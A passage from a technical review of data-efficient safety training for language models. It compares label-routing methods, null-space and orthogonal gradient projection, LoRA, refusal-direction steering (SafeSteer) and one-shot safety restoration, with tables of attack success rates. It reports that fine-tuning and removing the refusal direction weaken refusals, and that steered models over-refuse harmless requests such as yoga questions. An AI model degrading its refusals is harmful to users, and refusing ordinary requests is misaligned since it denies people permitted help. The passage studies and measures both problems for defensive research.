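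The advantage for reward models is less certain. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, DRTS averaged a gain of 0.277 and DeltaUCB 0.282, about the same as the 0.278 for random choice in the main comparison. After DPO, the two methods averaged gains of 0.114 and 0.101, still more than twice the gain from random choice.

The best DPO result came from DeltaQwen, which used no labels and assumed that a 32-billion-parameter model's answer is better than a 0.6-billion-parameter model's. PT-ALIGN relied on a similar assumption when it had a model write one safe answer and one deliberately toxic one. If the way a pair was made already shows which answer is better, a human label adds little. However, DeltaQwen did much worse with two other preference-training algorithms, and its pairs were poor training data for a reward model.

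This study did not query people either. A large Qwen model had scored all the answers in advance, and the experiment looked up the scores for the pairs each method selected. The prompts were general requests, and the DPO tests did not measure refusal.

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, included harmlessness in their tests and found little or no benefit from actively choosing which examples to label. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, in which the current model writes the answers that a judge then compares. Their active method selected the prompts with the least predictable answers, then the answer pairs with the largest difference in DPO's implicit reward. AI judges supplied all the labels. The active method's win rates were generally no better than those of random selection, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times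 as long.

The active method's one clear benefit was preserving general accuracy. When Gemma 2B was trained for harmlessness with one of the judges, its average accuracy on general benchmarks stayed about the same with active selection but fell by 9.6 percentage points with random selection, with a standard deviation of 15.9, because some runs collapsed. The difference was much smaller for the stronger models.

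Both DRTS and the method that Oh and colleagues tested look for large gaps between answers, so their results may differ because the answers they had to choose from were different. A single model's answers to a prompt are often similar in quality, whereas Melikidze and colleagues tested DRTS on answers from models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. When they kept only the 15 largest models, DRTS became much less effective. A developer whose answers all come from one well-trained model can expect less benefit from active selection, and random selection is a reasonable default.

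### Sending likely errors to people

Active learning still needs a label for every pair it selects. Another approach is to have an AI labeller judge every pair and ask people to correct its mistakes, which requires a way to find them. *RLTHF* (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback; Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to find the mistakes.

First, GPT-4o chooses the better answer in every pair, following a short description of the task and the criteria. A reward model then trains on these choices and scores the same pairs:

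gap = r(answer GPT-4o chose) − r(answer GPT-4o rejected)

The reward model mostly learns patterns that many of the labels share. A large positive gap between its scores for the chosen and rejected answers means the label fits those patterns. A gap near zero means the patterns don't clearly favor either answer, and a negative gap means the model scores the rejected answer higher.

The method sorts the pairs by gap and uses sharp bends in the resulting curve to separate the probably correct labels from the doubtful ones. It reverses labels with strongly negative gaps without human review. People label the next most doubtful pairs, 4% of the working set in each round.

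A new reward model then trains on the human labels, each repeated four times to give it more weight, and on the AI labels with larger gaps, which are less doubtful. This filter is strictest in the early rounds. The new model's scores produce a new ranking, people label another batch, and the loop repeats. After the last round, the reward model relabels the entire dataset.

Xu and colleagues ran the RLTHF loop on a random quarter of HH-RLHF's 161,000 training pairs. Preference accuracy on separate test pairs rose from 74.7% for GPT-4o to 89.6%, with human labels for 6% of the full dataset, or about 9,700 pairs. The paper reports that this gain was 15.9 times the gain from adding the same number of human labels to randomly chosen pairs, which implies that random selection raised accuracy by about 0.9 points.

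They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO on each set of labels, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each trained model's answers with the starting model's.

| Labels used for DPO | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6% random human labels | 52.5% |
| RLTHF, with 6% targeted human labels | 58.1% |
| All human labels, as collected | 51.0% |
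| All human labels, after cleaning by a reward model | 55.7% |

### Where RLTHF's gain comes from

Correcting 6% of the labels can directly account for at most six points of this gain. GPT-4o labels about 75 of every 100 pairs correctly, so even if all six pairs that people check are wrong, correcting them raises the total to 81. The full gain, from 74.7% to 89.6%, is 14.9 points, so at least 8.9 must come from the reward model applying what it learned from the corrections to other pairs. On the test pairs, which nobody corrected, the whole gain comes from generalisation.

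Generalisation depends heavily on how the reward model is trained. In a test that started from GPT-4o mini's labels, five rounds of targeted human labels raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. When the human labels were not repeated and doubtful AI labels were not filtered out, accuracy reached only 75.8%, about the same as with no human labels. The random baseline, as Xu and colleagues describe it, simply mixes human labels into the AI ones, so its poor result doesn't show how much of the gain comes from targeting. A fairer baseline would repeat the random human labels and filter the AI labels in the same way.

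The human labels are a bigger problem. The study reused stored labels instead of collecting new ones, and Xu and colleagues had altered many of them. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed the 25% of labels that didn't match its predictions. They used the result as the ground truth in every HH-RLHF experiment and took the "human" corrections from it. They explained that the original data contains many annotation errors, and the altered labels did produce a better model than the original ones.

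But each correction then uses information from the full set of human labels, which a developer who paid for only 6% of them would not have. A reward model can also more easily predict labels that another reward model has made consistent. An accuracy near 90% would be surprising on the original labels, because Anthropic's annotators agreed on only 63% of comparisons in the 2022 helpfulness data. The experiment shows that the loop can recover a cleaned set of labels from a small part of it, but not that 6% of ordinary human labels would have been enough.

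It is also unclear how much of the 14.9-point gain concerns harmlessness. HH-RLHF mixes helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the most helpful and harmless answer and reported a single accuracy for both, so the gain could come mostly from ordinary requests. Their other dataset consists of summaries of Reddit posts, and they did not measure attack success rate or over-refusal.

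### Routing with new human labels

A project at the Chinese company Skywork AI did ask people for new labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, began with public preference pairs, many of them unreliable. Annotators checked a small set, and the team tested a reward model on it. For each checked pair, the system retrieved similar unchecked pairs, with the number depending on p, the probability that the reward model gave to the answer people preferred:

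number retrieved = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, otherwise 8 · (1 − p), rounded up

A wrong prediction therefore brought in eight similar pairs, while a correct one with p = 0.9 brought in one. Language models labelled the new pairs, guided by the most similar human-labelled examples. The human labels show where the reward model is weak and how to judge such cases, but people don't have to correct every error.

In one round of labelling, Liu and colleagues found that filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples raised the score by 0.9 points over their unaided labels.

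The quality of the human annotation also made a large difference. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the score by 0.4 points. Those who also had guidelines for each pair, a search engine and AI assistants improved it by 3.2 points. A developer with a small budget may therefore gain more by spending more on each label than by buying more labels.

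On one benchmark, the finished 8-billion-parameter reward model picked the less harmful answer 82.8% of the time, compared with 56.8% for the company's earlier model of the same size. Helpfulness improved similarly, from 60.5% to 82.3%. These gains come from the whole process, which produced 26 million training pairs, not just from the human labels.

The second opinion can also come from a stronger model. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) found that sending the judge the pairs the reward model was uncertain about worked better than sending it the same number of random pairs. Such routing saves computation, but no person sees the difficult cases.

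### Confident errors and random audits

All of these routing methods rely on signs of doubt, but an AI labeller can be wrong without showing any. Suppose GPT-4o consistently prefers polite answers that explain how to hide a bribe. The reward model learns this preference from hundreds of examples and gives those labels a large positive gap. The method then treats them as reliable, keeps them for the next round and never shows them to a person.

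As a small safeguard, RLTHF has people check a sample of the most confident labels before the first round of corrections. The sample is less than 0.1% of the data, which would be at most about 160 pairs for all of HH-RLHF. This check would reveal a labeller that got the whole task wrong, but probably not one that got a single type of request wrong. If that type made up 0.5% of the confident pairs, a random sample of 160 would have a 45% chance of containing no examples of it. The Skywork project is more exposed to this problem, because its second stage processed tens of millions of pairs without any human checks and kept many of them simply because the reward model's output matched the existing label.

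A larger random audit can put a limit on these errors. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, describe a way to combine one with routing. Each item has an AI label and an uncertainty score. Experts first label a random sample of the whole dataset, including items on which the AI was confident. For any cut-off, the sample gives an estimate of the errors that would remain if the developer accepted every AI label with an uncertainty below it. To allow for chance, the method uses an upper bound on the error rate:

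upper bound = e + 1.645 · s / √n

Here e is the share of sampled items that fall below the cut-off and have a wrong AI label, s is the standard deviation of these errors (1 for an error, 0 otherwise), and n is the sample size. The factor 1.645 gives 95% confidence.

Suppose a developer can accept 3% wrong harm tags and audits 1,000 tags. With a cut-off of 0.2, 20 of the audited tags are both below the cut-off and wrong, so the estimated error rate is 2.0% and its upper bound is 2.7%. With a cut-off of 0.3, there are 30 such tags and the upper bound is 3.9%, which is too high. The method therefore sets the cut-off between 0.2 and 0.3, and experts label everything above it. With 95% confidence, at most 3% of the tags in the finished dataset are wrong.

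This guarantee holds even if the uncertainty scores are poor, because confident errors appear in a random sample as often as they occur in the data. But poor scores increase the number of expert labels needed. If the AI is confident and wrong about one group of items, the cut-off has to be low, so experts label many items that the AI got right. Candès and colleagues suggest using a small labelled sample to correct the scores separately for each group, so that more of the expert labels go to the group with the errors.

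The guarantee covers only average accuracy, which *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) calls "dataset-level" accuracy. All of the permitted 3% error could fall in one rare category of harm. A developer worried about a particular category has to audit it separately, with a sample large enough to give a useful bound.

Candès and colleagues tested the method on text, images and protein structures, where an expert's label can reasonably count as correct. Among safety labels, the method suits clearly defined harm tags better than preferences. If two annotators agree on 75% of preference pairs and each departs from the majority independently and equally often, then each departs on about 15% of pairs. An AI that always picks the majority's answer would differ from either annotator just as often. The method would count those differences as errors, so with a 3% error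 limit, people would have to label most of the pairs.

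## Keeping safety updates away from general abilities

The methods described so far reduce the safety data or the human work needed to produce it. Safety training often also requires mixing in general examples, because a model trained only on safety data can lose other abilities, as in the *DATA ADVISOR* experiment.

A developer may have to train a model several times to find a good mixture of safety and general data. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 4,000 safety examples and 4,000 to 20,000 general ones. More general data protected general abilities better but reduced the safety gain, and the balance also depended on which general dataset they used.

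Some methods instead restrict how the weights can change. They use a few general examples, or none, to work out which changes to avoid.

### Null-space constrained policy optimisation

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, introduced a method known as NSPO. It modifies group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes a group of answers to each prompt. If r_i is the reward for answer i, its advantage is

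A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose a guard model scores safe answers 1 and unsafe answers 0. If three of four answers to a prompt are safe, each safe answer has an advantage of 0.58 and the unsafe one has −1.73. If all four are safe, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

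GRPO normally includes the KL penalty used in RLHF, which discourages even changes that move the model away from harmful answers. NSPO drops the penalty and instead limits weight updates to directions that general text hardly uses.

Much of the computation in a language model consists of linear layers, which multiply an input vector k for each token by a matrix of weights W. Before training, Niu and colleagues run 1,000 general examples through the starting model, a mixture of common-sense instructions, mathematics and code. For each layer, they collect the input vectors of all the tokens as the columns of a matrix K, so the layer's outputs on this text are WK. If safety training changes the weights by D, and DK = 0, then

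(W + D)K = WK + DK = WK

The layer's outputs on the sampled text stay exactly the same, although its outputs on other text can change.

To find such changes, the method decomposes KKᵀ, which is much smaller than K because its size depends on the length of the input vectors and not on the number of tokens. Each eigenvector v of length one has the eigenvalue

λ = vᵀKKᵀv = sum over all tokens of (v · k)²

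If λ is zero, no sampled input has any component along v, so changing the layer's response to v doesn't affect the sampled text. These directions span the null space. If U is the matrix with these directions as its columns, the projection matrix is P = UUᵀ, and PK = 0. At each step, NSPO computes the ordinary safety gradient G for the layer and replaces it with GP, so WK stays the same throughout training.

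The idea comes from continual learning, the study of how to train a model on new tasks without losing its ability to do old ones. *Towards Better Plasticity-Stability Trade-off in Incremental Learning* (2021) describes the same kind of projection for networks that learn tasks in sequence.

### A two-dimensional example

Take a layer with two inputs, one output and weights W = (3, 1). The general sample contains two tokens, with inputs (1, 2) and (2, 4). Then

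KKᵀ = [5, 10; 10, 20]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The eigenvalue is 25 along (1, 2) and 0 along (2, −1). The null space is therefore the direction (2, −1), which gives

P = [0.8, −0.4; −0.4, 0.2]

Suppose ordinary safety training would add (1, 0) to the weights. Projecting this step gives (1, 0)P = (0.8, −0.4), so the new weights are (3.8, 0.6).

| Input | Where it comes from | Output before | After the ordinary step | After the projected step |
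|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | General sample | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| (2, 4) | General sample | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| (2, 1) | Harmful request | 7 | 9 | 8.2 |
| (2, 2) | General text outside the sample | 8 | 10 | 8.8 |

The projected step still changes the response to the harmful request, by 1.2 instead of 2, and leaves both sampled outputs unchanged. It does change the output in the last row, because (2, 2) is not a multiple of (1, 2).

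### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee therefore covers only inputs that are linear combinations of the sampled ones. A thousand examples cannot represent everything a model can do, but they may still protect abilities they don't include. When Niu and colleagues built K from mathematics alone, the model kept as much of its coding ability as when they built K from code, which suggests that different kinds of text share many of their input directions.

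In practice, the guarantee is also approximate. An input vector has a few thousand entries in models of this size, and the sample contains far more tokens than that, so hardly any direction has an eigenvalue of exactly zero. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) warns that with real data there may be no null space at all. NSPO therefore keeps every direction with an eigenvalue below 0.0005. If D uses only these directions, then

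‖DK‖² = sum of λ_i · ‖Dv_i‖² ≤ 0.0005 · ‖D‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Taking square roots, the total change in the sampled outputs is at most about 2.2% of the size of D. This is small for one layer, but the errors can add up over dozens of layers. The exact cut-off made little difference to safety. With a cut-off a hundred times higher, Qwen's ASR averaged 4.2% over six tests, compared with 4.7%.

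The equations also assume a plain gradient step. Developers usually train language models with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately and shrinks all the weights slightly (weight decay). Rescaling and weight decay can each break the condition DK = 0. In the example, rescaling the two weights' steps to equal size would turn (0.8, −0.4) into (0.8, −0.8), and the output for the sampled input (1, 2) would fall from 5 to 4.2. NSPO uses weight decay, but at its learning rate this shrinks the weights by only one part in 100 million per step, so rescaling is the greater concern.

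*UP-MOPD* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in training one model to imitate several specialist teachers. It gives an example in which a gradient step lowers the losses for two tasks, but rescaling one coordinate makes the same step raise one of the losses. In the paper's medical experiment, projecting the gradient before AdamW gave an average score of 59.0 over eight tests, about the same as no projection (59.1), while projecting the finished update gave 60.0. A developer could apply this simple correction to NSPO too.

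Niu and colleagues also prove that a small enough projected step will not make the safety objective worse. The proof uses the fact that the inner product of G and GP is ‖GP‖², which is never negative. But it can be zero or very small, and the theorem does not say how much progress remains after projection. For small steps, the projected update makes

‖GP‖² / ‖G‖²

of the progress that the ordinary one would make. In the example this is 80%. If the ordinary step had been along (1, 2), the projection would have removed all of it. Only an experiment can show how much of the safety gradient lies outside the directions that general text uses.

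### Safety results

Niu and colleagues applied NSPO to Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both of which already refused most harmful requests. They used about 11,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, and Llama Guard 4 scored the answers. The final evaluation used different judges, GPT-4 for six of the seven tests and a specialised classifier for SORRY-Bench. The table gives attack success rates.

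| Test | Llama before | Llama after NSPO | Qwen before | Qwen after NSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 1.36% | 0.06% | 1.28% | 0.29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 3.29% | 2.23% | 2.95% | 0.52% |
| HarmBench | 7.50% | 0.18% | 13.83% | 0.50% |
| JailbreakBench | 2.00% | 1.33% | 3.00% | 0.67% |
| SORRY-Bench | 34.15% | 16.81% | 41.88% | 19.54% |
| HarmfulQA | 1.89% | 0.12% | 3.26% | 0.11% |
| ALERT | 3.81% | 1.00% | 8.62% | 0.81% |

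Enough of the safety gradient evidently remained after the projection to produce large improvements in this experiment, although a later re-evaluation in *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) found no overall gain on the same Qwen model. W-DOOR, which trains a model on safe answers while lowering the probability of harmful ones, did about as well as NSPO on HarmBench with Qwen (0.51%) and better on SORRY-Bench (15.00%). But NSPO kept most general scores close to those of the starting models, whereas W-DOOR lost much of Qwen's mathematical ability.

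None of the seven tests measures over-refusal. The projection may offer little protection against it, since the general sample wasn't chosen to include harmless requests that sound dangerous. A reward based on whether an answer is safe doesn't discourage unnecessary refusals either.

Niu and colleagues also ran an ablation, which isolates the effect of the projection better than the comparison with other methods does. They trained the models with ordinary GRPO, with GRPO without its KL penalty, and with NSPO. GRPO without the penalty made the models much safer but damaged their general abilities, while ordinary GRPO preserved those abilities but lost much of the safety gain. NSPO kept most of the safety gain and most of the general abilities, which supports the idea that the direction of an update matters as well as its size.

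However, the ablation compares NSPO with only one strength of KL penalty, which the paper gives as 0.1 in one place and 0.001 in another. A value in between might have given a better balance. A fairer test would try several strengths and compare the best one with NSPO.

The projection takes little extra computation. A training step for Llama took 84.8 seconds with NSPO, 81.2 seconds with GRPO without the KL penalty, and 108.5 seconds with GRPO and the penalty. The penalty adds time because the starting model also has to process every answer. NSPO needs a decomposition for each layer before training and about 3 gigabytes more GPU memory than GRPO without the penalty.

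### The 40% figure

Niu and colleagues say that NSPO needs only 40% of the PKU-SafeRLHF data. The version they used has about 27,000 training examples, and their settings list 0.4 epochs, so they stopped training 40% of the way through a single pass over the data. Qwen's average ASR over six tests was 4.4% with 40% of the data and 4.2% with all of it. Their training logs also show that the reward had stopped changing by the 40% point and stayed near zero.

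GRPO could explain such a plateau. When the guard model rates every answer in a group as safe, the advantages are zero and the prompt has no effect on training. The starting models already answered most harmful prompts safely, so many groups probably had no effect from the beginning.

Ordinary GRPO might stop improving just as early, but Niu and colleagues trained the competing methods only on the full dataset. They also don't report NSPO's results with 5% or 10% of the data, so the minimum could be much lower than 40%. NSPO stopped benefiting from more data at 40% in this experiment, but that doesn't show that projection reduces the amount of safety data a model needs. The result is also weak evidence about human labels because a guard model supplied the reward.

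NSPO more clearly reduces the general data needed. It uses 1,000 general examples to build K and never trains on them, so it doesn't need preference pairs or good answers to imitate for general tasks.

### Projecting away from general-task gradients

A developer can also protect general abilities without recording layer inputs. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, use the loss on a few general examples. If g_ref is the gradient of that loss, a small change Δ to all the model's weights changes the loss by about

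g_ref · Δ

This is zero when Δ is at right angles to g_ref. Their method, orthogonal gradient projection, uses two such gradients, one from 200 examples of helpful answers and one from 200 examples of truthful answers. It finds two perpendicular vectors of length one, u₁ and u₂, that span the same plane as these gradients, and removes the part of the safety gradient g that lies in this plane:

g′ = g − (g · u₁)u₁ − (g · u₂)u₂

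This method blocks only two directions in a model with billions of weights, so it leaves far more freedom for safety training than NSPO does. Its protection is weaker, though, because it only keeps two average losses steady, and individual answers can get worse while an average stays the same. NSPO is designed to preserve the output for every sampled token in each layer.

The reference gradients also change as the model trains, so Sun and colleagues recompute them every 5 steps in DPO and every 30 in SFT. On a test of short factual questions, Qwen scored 3.4% after DPO with regular updates and 1.5% when they computed the gradients once, about the same as with no projection. There is less need to update K in NSPO, because each layer's inputs on the sampled text stay the same as long as the previous layer's outputs do.

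Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on 10,000 safety examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, with refusals written by GPT-4o mini. One comparison model was also trained on 10,000 general examples. Another used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights. In the table, "safety" is the score for resisting two jailbreak methods and "instructions" is accuracy in following precise instructions, both out of 100.

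| Training | General examples | SFT: safety | SFT: instructions | DPO: safety | DPO: instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 44.8 | 64.3 | 44.8 | 64.3 |
| Safety data only | 0 | 90.5 | 57.3 | 63.6 | 63.2 |
| Safety and general data | 10,000 | 70.4 | 53.4 | 46.9 | 62.9 |
| Orthogonal projection | 400 | 87.4 | 63.0 | 72.6 | 63.4 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 0 | 95.5 | 51.4 | 69.0 | 61.6 |

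In SFT, projection kept most of the safety gain and nearly all of the model's ability to follow instructions. In DPO, it made the model safer than training on the safety data alone did. Using as few as 50 examples for each gradient gave similar safety but somewhat lower instruction-following scores.

However, the general data was evidently a weak baseline for preserving instruction-following ability, since in SFT it lowered the instruction-following score more than safety data alone did. Using 400 examples for projection can work better than training on 10,000, but training on a better general dataset might work as well.

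SFT took 2 hours 56 minutes with projection, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes on safety data alone and 4 hours 5 minutes with general data mixed in. Projection used less general data and computation than mixing here, but more computation than training on safety data alone.

### Low-rank safety updates

Mou and colleagues go further and use no general examples. They use LoRA, which freezes the original weights W₀ and learns a change of the form

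ΔW = BA

where B has only r columns and A only r rows. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and r = 8, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. The change can respond to at most eight independent input directions, although nothing in the method forces those directions to avoid the ones that general tasks use.

The researchers trained three models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe answers. For comparison, they also updated all the weights, with and without 12,000 general examples. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on WildJailbreak and a score out of 10 for general conversation.

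| Training | General examples | Qwen2.5 7B: ASR | Qwen2.5 7B: chat | Llama 3.1 8B: ASR | Llama 3.1 8B: chat | Mistral 7B: ASR | Mistral 7B: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 40.1% | 7.65 | 18.3% | 7.43 | 56.7% | 6.55 |
| All weights | 0 | 0.1% | 6.64 | 0.1% | 6.06 | 0.0% | 3.08 |
| All weights | 12,000 | 16.3% | 6.80 | 15.3% | 7.10 | 29.4% | 5.83 |
| LoRA | 0 | 7.8% | 7.64 | 0.5% | 7.31 | 7.2% | 6.20 |

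LoRA gave better safety and better conversation than full training with the general data. Without that data, full training nearly eliminated successful attacks but caused severe over-refusal. Llama's score on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell from 54.5% to 9.3%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, probably because it refused to answer most of the questions.

Mou and colleagues attribute LoRA's success to a safety subspace that is nearly perpendicular to the directions the original model relies on. They compared the eight main input directions of the weight update, ΔW, with those of the original weights, W₀. On a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical), the highest similarity was generally below 0.1 with LoRA and above 0.4 with full training.

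But two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are likely to have low similarity by chance. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.016, and the highest of 64 such comparisons would be only around 0.04. The measurement shows that LoRA mostly avoids the eight strongest directions, but the original weights also respond to thousands of others, so it can't establish that the update avoids everything the model uses for general tasks.

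Sun and colleagues got less favourable results with LoRA. In their SFT experiment, LoRA made Qwen safer than full training did but reduced its instruction-following score from 64.3 to 51.4. When they followed SFT with DPO, the score fell to 29.4. They used more safety examples and different tests, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. But their results show that a low-rank update alone does not guarantee that a model will keep its abilities.

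Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, also found evidence against a separate safety subspace in five Llama and Qwen models. They identified the main directions in which safety training had changed the weights, then fine-tuned the models further on either mathematics or harmful answers. Keeping only the part of the new update that lay along the safety directions preserved more of both the mathematical improvement and the harmful behaviour than keeping a random part of similar size. These directions seem to strongly affect the model's behaviour in general.

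They then fine-tuned on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples and removed the part of the update along the safety directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did mathematical ability. This is a problem for methods that try to protect safety by isolating it in its own subspace. NSPO and orthogonal projection need only a change that improves safety without affecting the general examples they sample. Such a change can exist even if safety and general abilities share many directions, but the more they share, the less of the safety gradient remains after projection.

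## Reusing refusal behaviour the model already has

Niu and colleagues tested null-space projection on instruction-tuned models that already refused most harmful requests. Such models have already had safety training, and later training may be able to build on it with very little data. SafeSteer, a method from June 2026, uses 100 harmful prompts without answers. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a single prompt and answer to repair a model that further training has made unsafe.

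### Recognising harm without refusing

A model can comply with a harmful request even though its internal states mark the request as harmful. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained linear probes on eight chat models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied the probes unchanged to 138 versions of these models they had fine-tuned on ordinary data, such as general instructions, code or mathematics problems. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests the model answered rose by at least ten percentage points.

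At the last token of the request, the probes still ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one more than 99.8% of the time in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. The versions differed a few tokens later, at the end of the chat template, which is the fixed text between the request and the answer. There, the gap between harmful and harmless requests shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions with weakened refusal, and to 87% in the others.

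The ranking was near-perfect partly because the harmful and harmless test requests came from different collections. On requests from other sources, the probes ranked harmful requests above ordinary ones 83% to 96% of the time, even in the original models. A probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

### The refusal direction

An earlier experiment gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts through each of 13 chat models and averaged the hidden states for each kind. The refusal direction is the difference between the averages:

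r = (mean hidden state on harmful prompts) − (mean hidden state on harmless prompts)

Each combination of layer and token position in the template after the request gives a different r. The team used another 32 prompts of each kind to choose the r with the strongest effect on refusal and the least effect on other behaviour.

Adding r to the hidden states at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests. One refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction made the models refuse less, so it influences refusal rather than just correlating with it.

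### SafeSteer

In SafeSteer, Li and colleagues use this direction to turn the model they want to train into a teacher. They compute r from 160 harmful and 160 harmless prompts and add it at every token, without changing any weights. This teacher refused 96.5% to 100% of 805 harmless instructions, depending on the model, including one about how to clean a showerhead. That makes it too unhelpful to use as an assistant, but it supplies a refusal signal at any point in an answer. A system prompt telling the model to be safe was less reliable. Qwen2.5-7B had an average ASR of 4.46% with this prompt and zero with steering.

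The next step finds the tokens that the teacher favours when it refuses. The teacher writes eight short refusals to each of the 160 harmless prompts. At each position, the method compares the teacher's probability for every token v with that of the starting model:

Δ(v) = log(p_teacher(v) / p_start(v))

The 200 tokens with the highest values receive one vote each, and the 50 tokens with the most votes overall become the safety tokens. Voting stops a few extreme ratios from deciding the result. If the method is applied only to the first position, it finds openings such as "Sorry" and "Unfortunately". Over the first seven positions, it also finds words that give reasons, such as "illegal" and "harmful".

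The teacher has to write these texts itself. When Li and colleagues instead used text from the starting Llama-3-8B model, most of the selected tokens were line breaks, and training on them raised the attack success rate on JailbreakBench from 1% to 75%.

Finally, a student that begins as a copy of the starting model writes eight answers to each of 100 harmful prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. At every position in these answers, training compares the student's next-token probabilities, p_s, with the teacher's, p_t:

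loss = average over positions of Σ p_s(v) · log(p_s(v) / p_t(v))

The sum covers only the 50 safety tokens. If it covered the whole vocabulary, it would be the reverse KL divergence, which weights each difference by the student's probability instead of the teacher's. One pass over the 100 prompts, in batches of four, takes 25 training steps and doesn't require anyone to write or rate answers.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, of which "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" are safety tokens:

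| Token | Safety token | Student | Teacher | Term in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | Yes | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.18 |
| "Unfortunately" | Yes | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.11 |
| "Sure" | No | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1.66 |

The full reverse KL is 1.37, and SafeSteer's loss at this position is −0.29. Unlike a full KL divergence, this partial sum can be negative, and each of its terms is smallest when the student's probability equals the teacher's divided by e (about 2.72), not when the two match. The loss therefore falls as the student's probability rises to 0.22 for "Sorry" and 0.11 for "Unfortunately", both well below the teacher's values. If the student already gave "Sorry" a probability of 0.50, lowering it would reduce the loss. The method thus moves the student towards the teacher's refusals without requiring an exact match, even on the safety tokens.

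### Safety results and ablations

The table shows the average ASR over seven safety tests and the share of the 805 harmless instructions that each model refused, as measured by a search for typical refusal phrases.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Harmless refused before | Harmless refused after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87% | 0.91% | 2.24% | 3.98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59% | 1.48% | 1.37% | 2.73% |
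| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26% | 4.06% | 2.11% | 2.24% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.75% | 3.54% | 1.61% | 1.24% |

The 1.48% for Qwen2.5-7B appears slightly too low, since the seven scores reported with it average 1.60%. More than half of that model's improvement comes from SORRY-Bench, where its ASR fell from 19.3% to 7.3%.

Llama-3-8B hardly improved, although BFPO, a preference-training method that used the full PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, reduced the same model's ASR to 2.49% with about the same general ability. Li and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower for the Llama models than for the Qwen models, which may explain part of the difference between the families.

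The teacher refuses everything, but the student did not learn to do so. Its refusals of harmless instructions did roughly double on the Qwen models, from a low level. The instructions tested were ordinary ones, and harmless requests that sound dangerous would be a harder test.

In one ablation, applying the loss to the whole vocabulary instead of 50 tokens lowered the average score in mathematics and code on all four models, from 44.9 to 41.1 on Llama-3.2-3B and from 53.8 to 52.9 on Qwen2.5-7B. This supports restricting the loss to 50 tokens to protect those abilities. The comparison doesn't report ASR, so it doesn't show whether the full loss would have made the models safer.

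The other ablation rescales the safety tokens' probabilities to sum to one before comparing them. In the example, the student's values become 0.50 and 0.50, and the teacher's become 0.67 and 0.33. The loss is now zero whenever "Sorry" is twice as probable as "Unfortunately", whether their combined probability is 3% or 90%. Li and colleagues argue that, without a limit on this total, training raises the safety tokens' probabilities at the expense of all other tokens. Renormalisation reduced Qwen2.5-7B's ASR further, to 0.21%, but also reduced its average over five general tests from 69.2 to 66.1. On Llama-3.2-3B, the general average fell from 62.9 to 58.1 and the ASR rose slightly, to 4.23%.

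Li and colleagues state that SafeSteer relies on a model's existing ability to refuse, which instruction-tuned models have and purely pretrained models lack. They did not test any model larger than 10 billion parameters.

### Restoring safety with one example

*Safety at One Shot* studies models that have lost much of their safety. Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned aligned models on harmful answers, on ordinary tasks, or on a mixture of both. They then trained each damaged model for ten epochs on one example, in which a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the assistant briefly declines. The table shows ASR on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests, for models damaged by fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples and for models damaged by fine-tuning on a harmless dataset for writing SQL database queries.

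| Model | Original | After harmful data | Then one safety example | After SQL data | Then one safety example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% | 18.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% | 34.5% | 17.0% |
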